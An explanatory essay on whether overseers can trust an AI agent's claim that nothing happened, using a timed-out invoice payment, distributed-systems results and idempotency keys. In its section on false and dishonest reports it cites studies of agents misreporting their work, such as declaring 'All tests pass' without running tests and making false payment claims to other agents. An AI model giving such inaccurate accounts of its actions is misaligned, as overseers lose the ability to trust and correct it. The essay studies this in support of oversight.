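# Can an overseer trust a system's claim that nothing happened?

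## What does a system assert when it says that nothing happened?

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a language model, that acts by calling software tools. Agents pay bills, send email, open support tickets and release software, and the lasting results usually sit in systems that someone else runs, such as a payment company's ledger, a mail server or a code host. When an agent finishes its work, it reports on what it did, and sometimes the report is negative, for example that it sent no email or changed nothing beyond the task. Positive reports tend to come with something to look up, such as a receipt number, but negative ones usually don't, so the overseer (the person or organisation that must decide whether to believe the report) often has little to check them against.

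Part of the difficulty arises because networks lose messages and machines fail separately. The rest comes from the logic of negative statements and would remain even if every network worked perfectly.

### Invoice 118

Suppose a company tells an agent to pay invoice 118, for 480 dollars. The model cannot reach the payment service directly, so it writes a tool call, a structured instruction that names a tool and its inputs. Here the call names the payment tool and gives the supplier's account, the amount and the invoice number. The harness, which is the software around the model, turns the call into a request and sends it to the payment service. A service is any outside system that carries out requests. Each request sent to a service is an attempt, regardless of the outcome. An effect is a lasting change that a request causes in the service, in this case a payment of 480 dollars.

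The harness waits thirty seconds, gets no answer, and returns a timeout error to the model. The agent then tells the overseer, "No payment was made."

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with a statement that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For invoice 118, the report is a line in a transcript, and the outcome is whether the service's ledger has an entry.

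Definitions of "agent" vary. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the agent to include everything around the model that lets it act. For negative reports, it is useful to distinguish the model from the harness, because a harness can send requests that are never reported to the model. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested agents in Limbo, a sandbox of six simulated services. One test condition imitated common software defaults by silently repeating a failed request up to three times. Under such a default, one tool call for invoice 118 can result in four attempts.

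### Partial failure, timeout, idempotence, log

In a partial failure, one part of a system fails while the others keep running. The remaining parts cannot determine what the failed part did before they lost contact with it.

A timeout occurs when a caller stops waiting for an answer, and it does not show whether the service acted. The payment company Stripe's documentation page *Advanced error handling* warns customers that after a failed connection they might not know whether Stripe received or executed the request. In an example from UT Austin course slides, the client's screen shows a network timeout, but the server has created the requested item and its reply "died on the way back". The caller is then in the state of unknown outcome, where it does not know whether its request took effect. There are proofs that a caller cannot always leave this state without help from the service.

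An operation is idempotent if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, but sending 480 dollars is idempotent only if the service can recognise a repeated request. Services usually do this with an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to the request.

A log is a list of entries that a program writes as it works, normally in chronological order. An event leaves no entry if the program never detected it or wasn't set to record it.

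### Four claims in one sentence

"No payment was made" can carry at least four meanings, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others open.

| Claim | In full, for invoice 118 | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| No attempt | No request to pay the invoice ever went out. | One request, even a request that failed |
| No effect so far | An attempt went out and has produced no payment up to now. | A payment that already exists, whether or not a query shows it yet |
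| Final non-occurrence | The attempt has produced no payment and can no longer produce one. | An existing payment, or a request that could still go through |
| Nothing else happened | In the whole run, the agent caused no effect outside the task. | Any other effect: a payment of invoice 117, an email to the supplier, a changed bank detail |

In the example, "no attempt" is false, because a harness cannot time out waiting for the answer to a request it never sent. The claim would be true if, say, the harness held every payment above 400 dollars for human approval and nobody approved this one. An action stopped this way can even leave positive evidence. *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, a 2026 paper on controlling agents while they run, gives blocked, paused and aborted actions their own record, a "non-execution proof", which it treats as a complete result rather than a gap in the log. Such a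 record covers only the route on which the check sits. If the agent also has a web browser, it could send a payment that way.

The claim "no effect so far" needs a time attached. *FinalityBench* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a merchant whose payment systems disagree. In one case the merchant submits a capture (the instruction to collect a payment that the customer has authorised) at second 10, and it settles at second 300. An agent that takes over at second 120 can query the simulation's true event log directly, but the answer is "unknown" because there is no outcome yet. "The payment has not settled" is true at second 121 and false at second 301, even though nobody has sent another request in between. A report of no effect can also be false when it is made. In Li's sandbox, the search of sent mail runs 120 seconds behind, so a read-back (a query sent after a write to check whether it took effect)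 can come back empty when the email has already gone.

An overseer who plans to pay invoice 118 another way needs the agent's report to establish final non-occurrence. If the overseer sends a bank transfer after reading the report, and the original request then takes effect even though the caller has stopped waiting for it (a late commit), the supplier is paid twice, for a total of 960 dollars. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a test of how agents behave after timeouts, says that without a valid idempotency key, a retry is justified only when the evidence shows that the original attempt "has ended without an effect and cannot commit later". A weak "not found" does not show this, because the attempt may have failed for good, may still be running, or may have succeeded without being visible yet. In the last two cases, an unprotected retry produces a duplicate.

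Final non-occurrence does not hold while the request could still go through, even if it never does. It also applies to only one attempt, so if the harness sent four requests, the overseer needs it to hold for all four.

"Nothing else happened" is a claim about everything other than the requested action. It can be true even if the payment of invoice 118 went through, and false if the payment failed for good but the agent emailed the supplier an apology that nobody had requested. Li's grader counts duplicate payments separately from unrequested writes and damage to records that the task did not target. It can do so because the sandbox keeps a ledger of every effect in all six services. The overseer of a deployed agent has no such ledger, since the services belong to different companies and the overseer may not know every service the agent could reach.

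The claims about the invoice run from strongest to weakest. If no attempt ever went out, then no attempt has had an effect or can still have one. If no attempt has had an effect or can still have one, then none has had an effect so far. Neither inference holds in reverse. A refund doesn't make any of these claims true after the fact. It is compensation, a later action that offsets an effect but doesn't change the fact that it happened. Li scores it accordingly: "a refunded double charge was still charged."

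### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

One genuine receipt for invoice 118 proves that the payment exists, and the search can stop there. A similar charge isn't enough, because 480 dollars paid to the same supplier might belong to last month's bill. The slides from UT Austin warn against matching by resemblance and recommend matching on an identifier that the caller placed in the original request.

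The claim "No payment exists" covers every place and time where a payment could appear. The money might have left through another account or a second payment provider, or the request might be sitting in a queue. Each empty search rules out one place at one moment, so an overseer can search for a long time without ruling out every possibility.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines this question for claims such as "a person approves every external email". An audit can find such a claim contradicted, supported or undecidable. A single authenticated exception contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. Support requires evidence that the records captured every relevant action. The paper compares two possible histories of the same run. In one, the agent sends two emails, both with approval. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and leaves it out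 of its own log. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both, and "supported" would be wrong for one of them. Similarly, a log with no entry for invoice 118 is consistent with both no payment and an unrecorded payment.

Zhao's model assumes that the agent and its operators may omit actions but never invent them, and that independent parties record accurately. These assumptions make it easier to contradict a claim that nothing happened. If someone could forge receipts, it would be harder to prove that an action happened, too. Sometimes the violation is itself an absence, such as a missing approval. Contradicting the claim then also takes a complete record, because absence is harder to prove than presence, whichever side of a dispute it supports.

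An absence is easy to misread, even in a small, well-documented case. A Stripe payment object has a field for the most recent error. Stripe's *Error handling* cautions that an empty field does not prove the payment never failed, because Stripe clears the field when someone updates the object.

An overseer can close the gap with a complete record, in which the payment would have to appear if it existed, or with a guarantee that rules the payment out without any search. Courts have long accepted something a little weaker. In *United States of America, Appellee, v. William Eugene Robinson, Appellant* (1976), a bank robbery case before the Second Circuit, a US appeals court, the government used the lack of any record of receipt to show that a witness had not received a cheque on the day of the robbery. The court allowed this because, if an event would ordinarily leave a record, a missing record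 supports the inference that the event did not occur. The federal rule, as worded in the U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, requires a diligent search and a public office that regularly kept records of the matter.

"Regularly kept" is a weaker standard than "complete". The rule lets a court hear the evidence, but the inference can still be mistaken, whereas a claim that is "supported" in Zhao's sense can have no unrecorded exceptions. The courtroom standard may well be good enough for a 480-dollar invoice, but it would be a poor basis for a claim if nobody could repair the consequences of its being wrong.

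### False reports and dishonest reports

A report is false if it does not match the world, and dishonest if the agent states something it does not believe in order to mislead. Suppose the agent queries the payment service after the timeout, finds nothing, and writes "No payment was made", but the original request goes through ninety seconds later. If the sentence meant that no payment had been made so far, it was true when the agent wrote it. If it meant that the payment would never go through, it was false but not dishonest. An agent that reads a receipt for 480 dollars and then writes the same sentence is being dishonest.

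A report can also be true by luck. An agent that writes "No payment was made" right after the timeout, without checking, will be right whenever the request failed. Liu and colleagues address the same problem in scoring retries by marking a retry as unsupported if the evidence did not justify it, even when it turns out well. An overseer has reason to judge reports the same way.

There is little evidence about agents' motives for misreporting. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) uses "overclaim" for an agent's misreport of the actions it performed, whatever the cause, and notes that AI developers now check their own models for it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports with their session logs. One agent declared "All tests pass" after twelve actions, none of which ran a test. The paper classes the report as unsupported and adds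 that agents making such reports may well have believed they had reached the state they described.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger set of cases, drawn from 2,583 emails between agents running competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. The emails contained 137 false claims about payments. The agents could have checked every one with a banking tool, and for 73% of the claims, the agent had looked at the ledger within the preceding simulated day. But when an AI judge read summaries of the reasoning behind 131 emails with false factual claims, it found a confirmed intent to mislead in none. Two other judge models found it in 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. The true figures could be higher because the judges saw only summaries, and the study concludes that intent is neither established nor excluded.

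Whether to pay invoice 118 again depends on whether the payment exists or could still appear, whatever the agent's motive was. The motive matters more when the overseer decides how far to rely on the agent's next report.

### Where support can come from

The payment service is the obvious place to check. It holds the ledger in which the 480 dollars would appear, and its records may show whether a request is still in progress. The agent can also give its own account, which takes almost no effort to get and may cover steps that nobody else saw, but the agent's report is the one in doubt.

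Complete records from the harness, or from a gateway that every request must pass through, can show attempts as well as effects. But *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) points out that when a search of a complete record finds no matching event, this establishes only that trusted instruments did not observe one.

Limits on a system's actions also support its claim that nothing happened. Stripe advises customers to use a restricted key with only the permissions their requests need, and software whose key lacks permission to create payments cannot create one with that key. Zhao points out that a configuration shows what an agent could do, while only the record of a run shows what it did. But a configuration can also support a claim that the agent did not do something, by showing that the agent was unable to do it.

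An organisation that runs the same agent thousands of times may want assurance that nothing happened in any of those runs. It then has to search thousands of transcripts for an exception that may occur in only one, and judge how likely it was that its search would have found one.

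## Why can a caller not tell whether a timed-out request took effect?

The harness sent a request to pay invoice 118, waited thirty seconds and received no reply. This could have happened in several ways. The network may have dropped the request before it reached the payment service. The service may have made the payment and sent a reply that the network dropped. The service's machine may have crashed while processing the request, before or after it wrote the payment to the ledger. Or everything may be working, with the request still in a queue behind other customers' payments.

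| What happened | Is there a payment when the harness gives up? | Can this attempt still produce one? |
|---|---|---|
| The network lost the request | No | No |
| The service paid and the network lost the reply | Yes | It already has |
| The service crashed before recording the payment | No | Yes, if the service resumes unfinished work after a restart |
| The service crashed after recording the payment | Yes | It already has |
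| The request is still in progress | No | Yes |

In every row, the harness receives no response for thirty seconds, and what it or the model does next can depend only on that. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) bases a definition of knowledge on this observation. A process (a running program) knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible run of the system in which the process would have the same information. By this definition, the harness does not know that the payment failed, even if it did, because the payment went through in some run that looks identical to the harness.

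Li gives a version for agents. Two outcomes of a request are observation-equivalent for a given response if they are equally likely to produce it and every query sent before the effect becomes visible returns the same result under both. After a timeout, three outcomes are observation-equivalent: the request never ran, it ran but the reply was lost, or it will run later. An explicit error may be no more informative. Some of Li's simulated services answer with HTTP 500, a general code for an internal server error, which can arrive whether or not the service has already carried out the request. Li kept the responses byte-for-byte identical so that they did not reveal whether the request had taken effect, and the agents' first moves after a timeout did not depend on whether it had.

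### Why one machine does not have this problem

In an ordinary procedure call, a program passes inputs to a named piece of code on the same machine, pauses, and continues when that code returns a result. In 1984, Birrell and Nelson described in *Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* a system built at Xerox that made a call to another machine look like a call on the same one. They hoped to remove the unnecessary difficulties of networked programming and leave only the fundamental ones, such as the independent failure of components.

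"Implementing Remote Procedure Calls" describes a system that lets a program call a procedure on another machine. If a call returns a result, the system guarantees that the other machine has run the procedure exactly once. If the call ends in an error, the procedure has run once or not at all, and "the user is not told which". The user also cannot tell whether the other machine crashed or the network failed.

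The calling machine resends a message until it receives an acknowledgment, so the other machine may receive several copies. To guarantee that a call runs "at most once", the system gives each call an identifier. The receiving machine keeps a table of the latest call from each caller and discards copies of calls it has already seen. For invoice 118, this would prevent resent messages from causing a second payment, but the harness still could not determine whether the invoice had been paid at all.

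Birrell and Nelson also let the caller check on a long call. While it waits, the calling machine sends small probe messages, the first after slightly more than one round-trip time and later ones at intervals that grow to five minutes. As long as the other machine acknowledges the probes, the caller keeps waiting, with no time limit. A failed probe reveals a crash or a broken connection, but an acknowledged probe does not show that the work is progressing, because the machine can acknowledge probes while the procedure is stuck. A harness that gives up after thirty seconds avoids the endless wait, but it sometimes gives up on requests that are proceeding normally.

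In *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994), Waldo, Wyant and two colleagues at Sun Microsystems argue that trying to make remote calls look local is a mistake. They accept that remote calls are slower, by four to five orders of magnitude at the time, and that engineers might one day hide the difference, but they think nobody can hide partial failure. When something fails inside one machine, either everything that was working together stops, or a central authority such as the operating system can detect what stopped and inform the rest. Separate machines have no such authority and no shared state that a program could examine to find out what went wrong, so a caller cannot tell a broken network link from a broken machine at the other end.

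Suppose the company kept its invoice list and its bank ledger in one program on one computer. A power cut would stop the whole program, leaving no part running that had to decide whether to pay again. After the restart, the program could inspect its own disk. Waldo and colleagues write that one can always know the state of a local system after a failure. That is slightly too strong, because a power cut can leave a half-written file, but the program can still read that file. After a timeout, the harness is still running and has to do something next, but it cannot read the disk that would show whether the payment was made.

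The paper illustrates the consequences with a story about a work queue. A programmer's application keeps crashing because requests to the queue time out, so the programmer changes it to repeat each request until it succeeds. The timeouts disappear, but some jobs now run two, three or four times, because some of the requests that timed out had succeeded. The queue cannot discard the repeats because nothing in a request distinguishes a repeat from a new, identical job. The programmer blames the company that sold the queue, but better code on either side would not help unless the interface changed so that each request carried an identifier.

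Sun's own Network File System let programs open files on another machine with the commands they used for local files, but those commands had no way to indicate that the other machine might or might not have carried out a request. Administrators could choose to have the system report an error when the file server did not answer, but programs that did not expect such errors could then corrupt their files. At first, administrators tried unsuccessfully to fix this by adjusting the length of the timeout and the number of retries. Most ended up choosing the other setting, which makes a program hang until the server comes back.

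### The Two Generals

When a reply can go missing, asking for a confirmation of the reply, or a confirmation of that confirmation, does not solve the problem. Computer scientists have known this since the 1970s and usually explain it with a story about two generals, which Halpern and Moses tell as follows.

Two divisions of an army are camped on two hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between. They win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone loses. They have not agreed on a plan, and neither general will attack unless sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by messenger. The trip takes an hour, and the enemy may capture the messenger on the way.

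General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A does not know that it arrived, so A will not attack yet. General B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives. B knows that A was waiting for it but cannot tell whether A received it, so now B will not attack. If A acknowledges the acknowledgement, A will be in the same position B was just in. The generals never reach a point where both are sure, even if every message arrives.

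To show that every approach fails, not just this one, suppose that some protocol (a fixed set of rules for what to send and when to attack) guarantees that the generals attack together or not at all. Suppose also that in some run they do attack, after a certain number of messages have arrived.

1. Take the last message that arrived, and suppose that A sent it to B.
2. Now imagine a run in which the enemy captures that messenger and every later one. A receives exactly what A received before, so A attacks as before.
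3. The protocol guarantees that B attacks whenever A does. So B attacks too, although the last message never came.
4. The generals have now attacked together with one message fewer. Repeat the argument on the new last message, and keep going until no messages are left.

Under the protocol, the generals would then attack together without any communication, which they had no plan to do. So no such protocol exists. A protocol can guarantee that neither division attacks alone only if neither ever attacks.

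Halpern and Moses also prove a stronger version. Even if the generals don't have to attack at the same moment, no protocol can guarantee that when one attacks, the other eventually will. This version applies to invoice 118. The service's "attack" is making the payment, and the company's is marking the invoice as paid. The service does not pay without a request, and the company does not mark the invoice without a reply. If the network can lose any message, no exchange of confirmations guarantees that the service's ledger and the company's books will eventually agree, unless the service never pays.

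A caller can learn some things for certain over an unreliable network, although people sometimes take the Two Generals to show otherwise. When B's acknowledgement arrives, A learns that B received the message, just as the harness would learn of the payment from a receipt. The generals are stuck because each needs to be sure of what the other is sure of, and each message that arrives adds only one more layer of this knowledge. An overseer deciding whether to pay invoice 118 again doesn't need the payment service to know what the overseer knows. The overseer's simpler problem is that no receipt came, and a missing receipt fits every row of the table.

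The argument also allows A and B to coordinate with high probability. Suppose the enemy has a one in ten chance of capturing each messenger, independently of the others. If A sends three messengers with the same message and attacks regardless, and B attacks if any of them arrives, A attacks alone one time in a thousand. Repeating a payment request in this way is dangerous unless the service can recognise the copies.

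### A slow machine and a dead one

Halpern and Moses show that the generals still cannot guarantee a simultaneous attack if the network eventually delivers every message but has no upper limit on how long delivery takes.

If delays have no limit, a caller cannot distinguish a slow service from a dead one. Suppose the caller declares a service dead after one minute without a reply. A working service could still reply after sixty-one seconds. During the first minute, the caller sees no difference between that service and a dead one, so it declares both dead and is wrong about the working one. A one-hour timeout has the same problem, because a reply could take an hour and a second.

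*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) shows how this uncertainty limits agreement between machines. It considers asynchronous systems, in which there is no limit on how long a message or a computing step may take and the processes have no synchronised clocks. The protocols it covers are deterministic, involve two or more processes, can reach either of two decisions, and never let two processes decide differently. The paper proves that every such protocol has a run in which no process ever decides, even though at most one process stops and every message to a working process eventually arrives.

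The proof constructs a run in which the system never decides. A state is open if both decisions are still possible from it. Fischer and colleagues show that every such protocol has an open starting state. They then show that from any open state, one can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some other steps, and end up in an open state again. Repeating this delivers every message and gives every process its turn, forever, without reaching a decision. No process fails in this run. The protocol still gets stuck because it has to allow for the possibility that a silent process is dead, and it can never establish that the process is merely slow.

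They had in mind the problem of getting several databases to all install a transaction or all discard it. For example, a transfer between two banks must appear in both ledgers or in neither. According to the theorem, every protocol for this has a period when one unresponsive machine can hold up the rest indefinitely.

The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that a caller cannot tell a slow process from a dead one. This assumption is stricter than real conditions, since real machines have clocks and most networks deliver most messages within seconds. Fischer and colleagues say that agreement may be possible in practice under realistic assumptions about timing, or under a weaker requirement, such as reaching a decision with probability 1. How much of the difficulty remains for invoice 118 depends on whether anyone can state and justify a limit on how long the payment service might take.

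### A request that lands late

After the timeout, an agent can send a read-back and repeat the request only if it finds no payment. This works if the original request has already taken effect or never will. It fails if there is a late commit, where the request takes effect after the read-back, and Li proves that no better way of checking can fix this.

The proof concerns a request that is not idempotent, sent to a service that doesn't accept idempotency keys. The request times out, and Li compares two worlds. In one, the original request never takes effect. In the other, it takes effect after a delay of *δ*, counted from the timeout. Queries run behind by a lag of *λ*, so a payment does not show up in them until *λ* after it happens. A policy is any rule for what the agent does next, including a rule with random choices, as long as it depends only on what the agent has observed. Suppose the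 policy always completes the task within a time *T* in the world where the original request came to nothing. Then whenever

*δ* > *T* + *λ*,

the same policy always produces a duplicate in the world where the request lands late.

To see why, suppose *T* is 5 minutes, the lag is 2 minutes, and the original request times out at noon but lands at 12:10. The condition holds because the 10-minute delay is longer than *T* plus the lag, which is 7 minutes.

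If the network lost the request, only a new request can get the invoice paid. The agent always finishes by 12:05, so it must send a new request by then. Suppose it checks the ledger a few times, finds no payment, and sends the new request at 12:04. Now suppose instead that the original request is delayed and will arrive at 12:10, and that no query can show the payment before 12:12. The agent's checks before 12:04 still find no payment. Since it has the same observations and follows the same policy, it sends the new request at 12:04 in this case too.

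| Time | The network lost the original request | The original request lands late |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The request times out | The request times out |
| 12:01 to 12:03 | Queries show no payment | Queries show no payment |
| 12:04 | The agent sends a second request, which pays 480 dollars | The agent sends a second request, which pays 480 dollars |
| 12:10 | Nothing happens | The original request pays another 480 dollars |
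| 12:12 | Queries show one payment | Queries show two payments |

Li's condition allows more than it needs to. A request that landed at 12:06 would also cause a double payment, because the agent has committed itself by 12:05 and the ledger shows no difference before then.

An agent that retries only some of the time still makes both errors. If it retries within five minutes in 70% of the cases where the network lost the request, it must also do so in 70% of the cases where the request will land at 12:10, because it cannot tell the two apart. It therefore leaves the invoice unpaid after five minutes in 30% of the cases where the request was lost, and pays it twice in at least 70% of the cases where the request was only delayed.

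The same reasoning applies to the agent's reports. Suppose that whenever the network loses a request, the agent reports within five minutes that the payment can no longer happen. Then it will make the same report at 12:05 even if the payment will happen at 12:10. This is true however honest or intelligent the agent is. To always report promptly and correctly that a payment can no longer happen, the agent needs information that the ledger queries do not contain.

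The proof holds only if the agent knows of no limit on *δ*. If the service guaranteed that every request takes effect within ten minutes or never, the agent could wait ten minutes plus the lag and then check. Li notes that few services document such a limit. The proof also requires that queries show only finished payments. If callers could see requests in progress, they could tell the two worlds apart.

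It is harder to say how often real requests land late. In some of Li's simulations, requests land 90 seconds after the agent sends them, and in others after a random delay of between 40 seconds and 2 hours. Li chose these delays for the experiment and did not measure them on a real payment service. An overseer may reasonably think a payment is unlikely to land two hours late, but that judgement about the service needs a basis other than the empty query.

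### When silence is evidence

Unlike in the cases so far, silence can be informative to the caller when message delays have a known limit. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (2022) contrasts asynchronous systems, which have no such limit, with synchronous ones, which do. The computer scientists Chandy and Misra proved that a process in an asynchronous system can learn about events elsewhere only through a chain of messages leading from there to it. Leslie Lamport pointed out that in a synchronous system, a process can also convey information by not sending a message.

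Suppose a monitor at the payment company always sends the overseer an alert if a payment for invoice 118 goes through, alerts arrive within one minute, and neither the monitor nor the network ever fails. If no alert has arrived one minute after a given moment, the overseer can conclude that no payment had gone through by that moment. Goren and Moses (2018), in *Silence*, worked out when this kind of conclusion still holds if machines can crash.

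If the monitor can crash, the overseer can conclude only that there was no payment or that the monitor failed. Goren and Moses point out that this weaker conclusion is sometimes enough. In some protocols for database transactions, for example, a machine may cancel the transaction if someone objected or if something failed, so it doesn't need to know which. The conclusion is not enough for an overseer about to send 480 dollars by bank transfer, because the monitor may have crashed just before it could report the payment.

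With more monitors, silence can again show that there was no payment. Suppose at most *f* machines can crash, and *f* + 1 monitors would each send an alert if there were a payment. If all of them stay silent, at least one must be working, and it would have reported a payment. With at most one crash, two monitors are enough. In the formal version, each monitor must send a message unless it knows that there was no payment. A monitor that can no longer read the ledger must therefore send an alert too, because otherwise it could stay silent even if there had been a payment.

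Goren and Moses also prove a minimum requirement for learning one kind of fact from silence, the value that another process started with. Under their Silent Choir Theorem, if a process learns this value without a chain of messages from the source, then more than *f* processes, counting the source, must either have received word of the value by the previous round or fail during the run. Otherwise the learning process could not rule out a run in which the value was different, the source crashed immediately, and every process that might have noticed crashed before passing it on.

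One of their protocols shows how a system can safely act on silence. Five databases, one of which is the coordinator, must agree on whether to install a transaction, and at most two of them can crash. In the first round, each of the four other databases sends the coordinator a message if it is in favour. If the coordinator receives all four messages and is also in favour, it sends a message to two of the four in the second round. If no message was missing, no database sends anything in the third round, and every database installs the transaction because it received nothing. If a message was missing, the coordinator and the two databases it should have written to would broadcast an error. At most two of these three can have crashed, so at least one would be left to send the error. The protocol uses six messages and three rounds, whereas an earlier protocol with as few messages needed nine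 rounds.

These results also help explain why a caller learns so little from a timeout. Silence is evidence for a claim only if a message would have come had the claim been false. A payment service normally replies to every request, whether it has paid or refused to pay. A missing reply therefore suggests that something went wrong or is taking a long time, but it doesn't favour "no payment" over "payment".

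The monitors in the example must meet demanding conditions. Goren and Moses assume that links between machines are reliable and that a machine follows its instructions faithfully until it crashes, so their results don't cover a monitor that misreports. The number of crashes also has to stay within the assumed limit. Two monitors in the same building, on the same power supply, can easily fail together, in which case silence from both is no stronger evidence than silence from one.

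### Learning the outcome later

A caller who cannot tell at 12:05 whether the payment was made may still be able to find out tomorrow. In most of the sequences of events that could have caused the timeout, there is a fact about whether the payment exists, and the service's ledger will show it once the network recovers. None of these results rules this out, because the Two Generals argument is about guarantees of joint action and Li's is about acting by a deadline.

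*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes a way for agents to make changes safely that allows for this uncertainty. The service stores an identifier for each request in the same step as the effect, so that neither can exist without the other. If the reply is lost after the service has acted, the caller enters a state named "outcome unknown". It leaves that state by querying the identifier or by repeating the request with the same identifier.

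The design also reserves the agent's permission to act while the outcome is open. Only authoritative proof that the first attempt has ended without effect can free that permission for another request; a timeout or a missing receipt is not enough. If the proof never comes, the permission stays locked, which the paper accepts as a limit on progress and not on safety. Under this rule, the supplier of invoice 118 would wait for as long as the question stayed open, but the agent could not pay twice.

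## Do exactly-once guarantees and idempotence settle the question?

The supplier of invoice 118 would not have to wait if the company could send the request again without risking a second payment. To make this possible, messaging systems advertise "exactly-once" processing and payment companies accept idempotency keys. When these work, an agent can safely try again. But they don't show whether the first attempt paid the supplier, so an overseer who needs to know that no money moved learns little from them.

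### Delivery and effect

Apache Kafka stores messages in logs for other programs to read in order. Its documentation defines three guarantees. Under "at most once", Kafka may lose a message but never delivers one twice. Under "at least once", it never loses a message but may deliver one more than once. Under "exactly once", it processes each message once and only once.

Suppose a worker program reads the message "pay invoice 118" from such a log. It has to pay the invoice and also save its position in the log so that a replacement can continue from there after a crash. If the worker saves its position and crashes before paying, the replacement starts at the next message and nobody pays the invoice (at-most-once behaviour). If the worker pays and crashes before saving its position, the replacement reads the same message and pays again (at-least-once behaviour). Neither order gives exactly-once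 behaviour, which would require the two steps to happen together or not at all.

Delivering a message is also different from producing its effect. If a queue delivers the message about invoice 118 once, to a worker that crashes before paying, the invoice stays unpaid. If it delivers the message five times, to a service that discards repeats, the invoice can still be paid only once. Even when a queue delivers every task exactly once, Brooker (2014) knows of no good general way to make the tasks' effects happen exactly once, and suspects that none exists. The simplest solution that works in practice is to make the tasks idempotent.

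Confusing attempts with effects can also make an agent give up too early. In *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, Retinraj (2026) gave two OpenAI models simulated tasks that called for exactly one invoice, ticket or charge. The first request had timed out without taking effect, so the models needed to resend it. With the original wording, they completed 10 of 288 tasks, apparently because they read "exactly one" as a limit on attempts. When Retinraj added a sentence explaining that it referred to the final effect, not the number of attempts, they completed 276 of 288.

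### Where Kafka's guarantee stops

Kafka can prevent duplicates inside its own logs. A program may lose its connection before it learns whether Kafka stored its message, and then send the message again. *KIP-98 Exactly Once Delivery and Transactional Messaging*, by Gustafson, Junqueira and colleagues, proposed the mechanism that handles this. Kafka gives each writing program an ID, and the program numbers its messages. Kafka accepts a message only if its number is exactly one higher than the last one stored from that program. A lower number means the message is a duplicate, and a higher number means earlier messages are missing. The numbering alone protects only a single session, because a program that restarts gets a new ID and any message it sends again looks new. To extend the protection across restarts, the program's developers have to supply a permanent ID.

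Kafka's transactions solve the worker's problem by combining its two steps. Kafka stores a reader's position as a message in one of its own logs, so a worker that reads from one Kafka log and writes to another can put its results and its new position into one transaction. Either both count or neither does. If the worker crashes halfway, its position reverts to the old value. Programs set to read only committed messages never see the abandoned results, but programs using Kafka's default setting do.

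This arrangement does not cover payments. Suppose the worker reads "pay invoice 118" and calls the payment service, which pays. The worker then crashes before it can commit the message "invoice 118 paid". Kafka aborts the transaction and moves the position back, but it cannot reverse the 480-dollar payment. Anyone who reads the committed messages at this point finds no trace of the payment. A replacement worker then reads the same instruction and sends a new request to the payment service.

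According to Apache Kafka's documentation, exactly-once delivery to another system generally requires that system's cooperation, for example by storing the worker's log position in the same place as the worker's output. A payment company is unlikely to keep a customer's log position in its ledger, but it may agree to store a short label with each payment.

### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) give a general reason for such limits in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*. They argue that some functions require "the knowledge and help of the application standing at the end points". A lower layer, such as the network, can offer only an incomplete version of these functions, which may still be worth having because it improves performance.

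"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses as its main example a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk may return bad data, the software may garble the file in memory, the network may drop or repeat packets, and either machine may crash. A perfectly reliable network removes only one of these dangers. The program still has to read the finished copy back from the disk, compute a checksum (a number that almost certainly changes if the data changes) and compare it with the original's checksum.

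Programmers at MIT used a network that checked every packet on each hop between machines. One machine along the route occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data within its own memory, where the checks did not apply. Over time, this corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings.

Acknowledgements have the same weakness. ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a notice for every message it delivered, but the notices were of little use to applications because they didn't show whether the other machine had acted on the message. Only the application at the far end could confirm that. For invoice 118, a notice that the request had reached the payment company would rule out a lost request but wouldn't show whether the company had paid.

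A network can also discard duplicate messages that it created itself, but it treats a second request from the harness as a new message. Only the payment software can match the two requests, and only if they carry an identifier.

Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline, not an absolute rule, and warn that finding the right end points takes care. For example, the payment company may pass its orders on to a bank, and its request to the bank can time out just as the harness's request did. The harness's label protects only the request to the payment company, so the payment company has to protect its request to the bank separately.

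### How an idempotency key works

An operation *f* is idempotent if *f*(*f*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) for every starting state *x*. An idempotency key turns "send 480 dollars", which is not idempotent, into "make the payment labelled K unless it already exists", which is.

1. Before the first attempt, the harness generates a key and saves it with the details of the payment.
2. The harness sends the request together with the key.
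3. The service looks up the key. If the key is new, the service reserves it by storing it with the amount and the account. It does this in one indivisible step, so that two requests arriving together cannot both claim the key.
4. The service makes the payment and stores the result under the key. These changes have to be atomic, which means that either both happen or neither does.
5. The service sends its reply.
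6. If another request arrives with the same key, the service makes no new payment. It returns the stored result, or an answer to try again later if the original request is still in progress.

If step 4 were not atomic, the service would have the same problem as the Kafka worker. If it paid and crashed before storing the result, the next request could make it pay again. If it stored "paid" and crashed before paying, it would later return a receipt for a payment it never made. A database transaction prevents both errors, as long as the key and the payment are in the same database.

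Stripe saves the result of the first request under a key, even if it is a 500 error, and returns it for every repeat. A harness that received a 500 error and repeats the request with the same key will get the error again, and still won't have a receipt. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company saves nothing if it rejects a request before execution begins, for example because it conflicts with another request in progress. The harness can then try again with the same key.

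Other services follow their own rules. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin) proposes a standard way to send keys over the web, but it was still a draft as of its 22 October 2026 update.

### Why a keyed retry is safe

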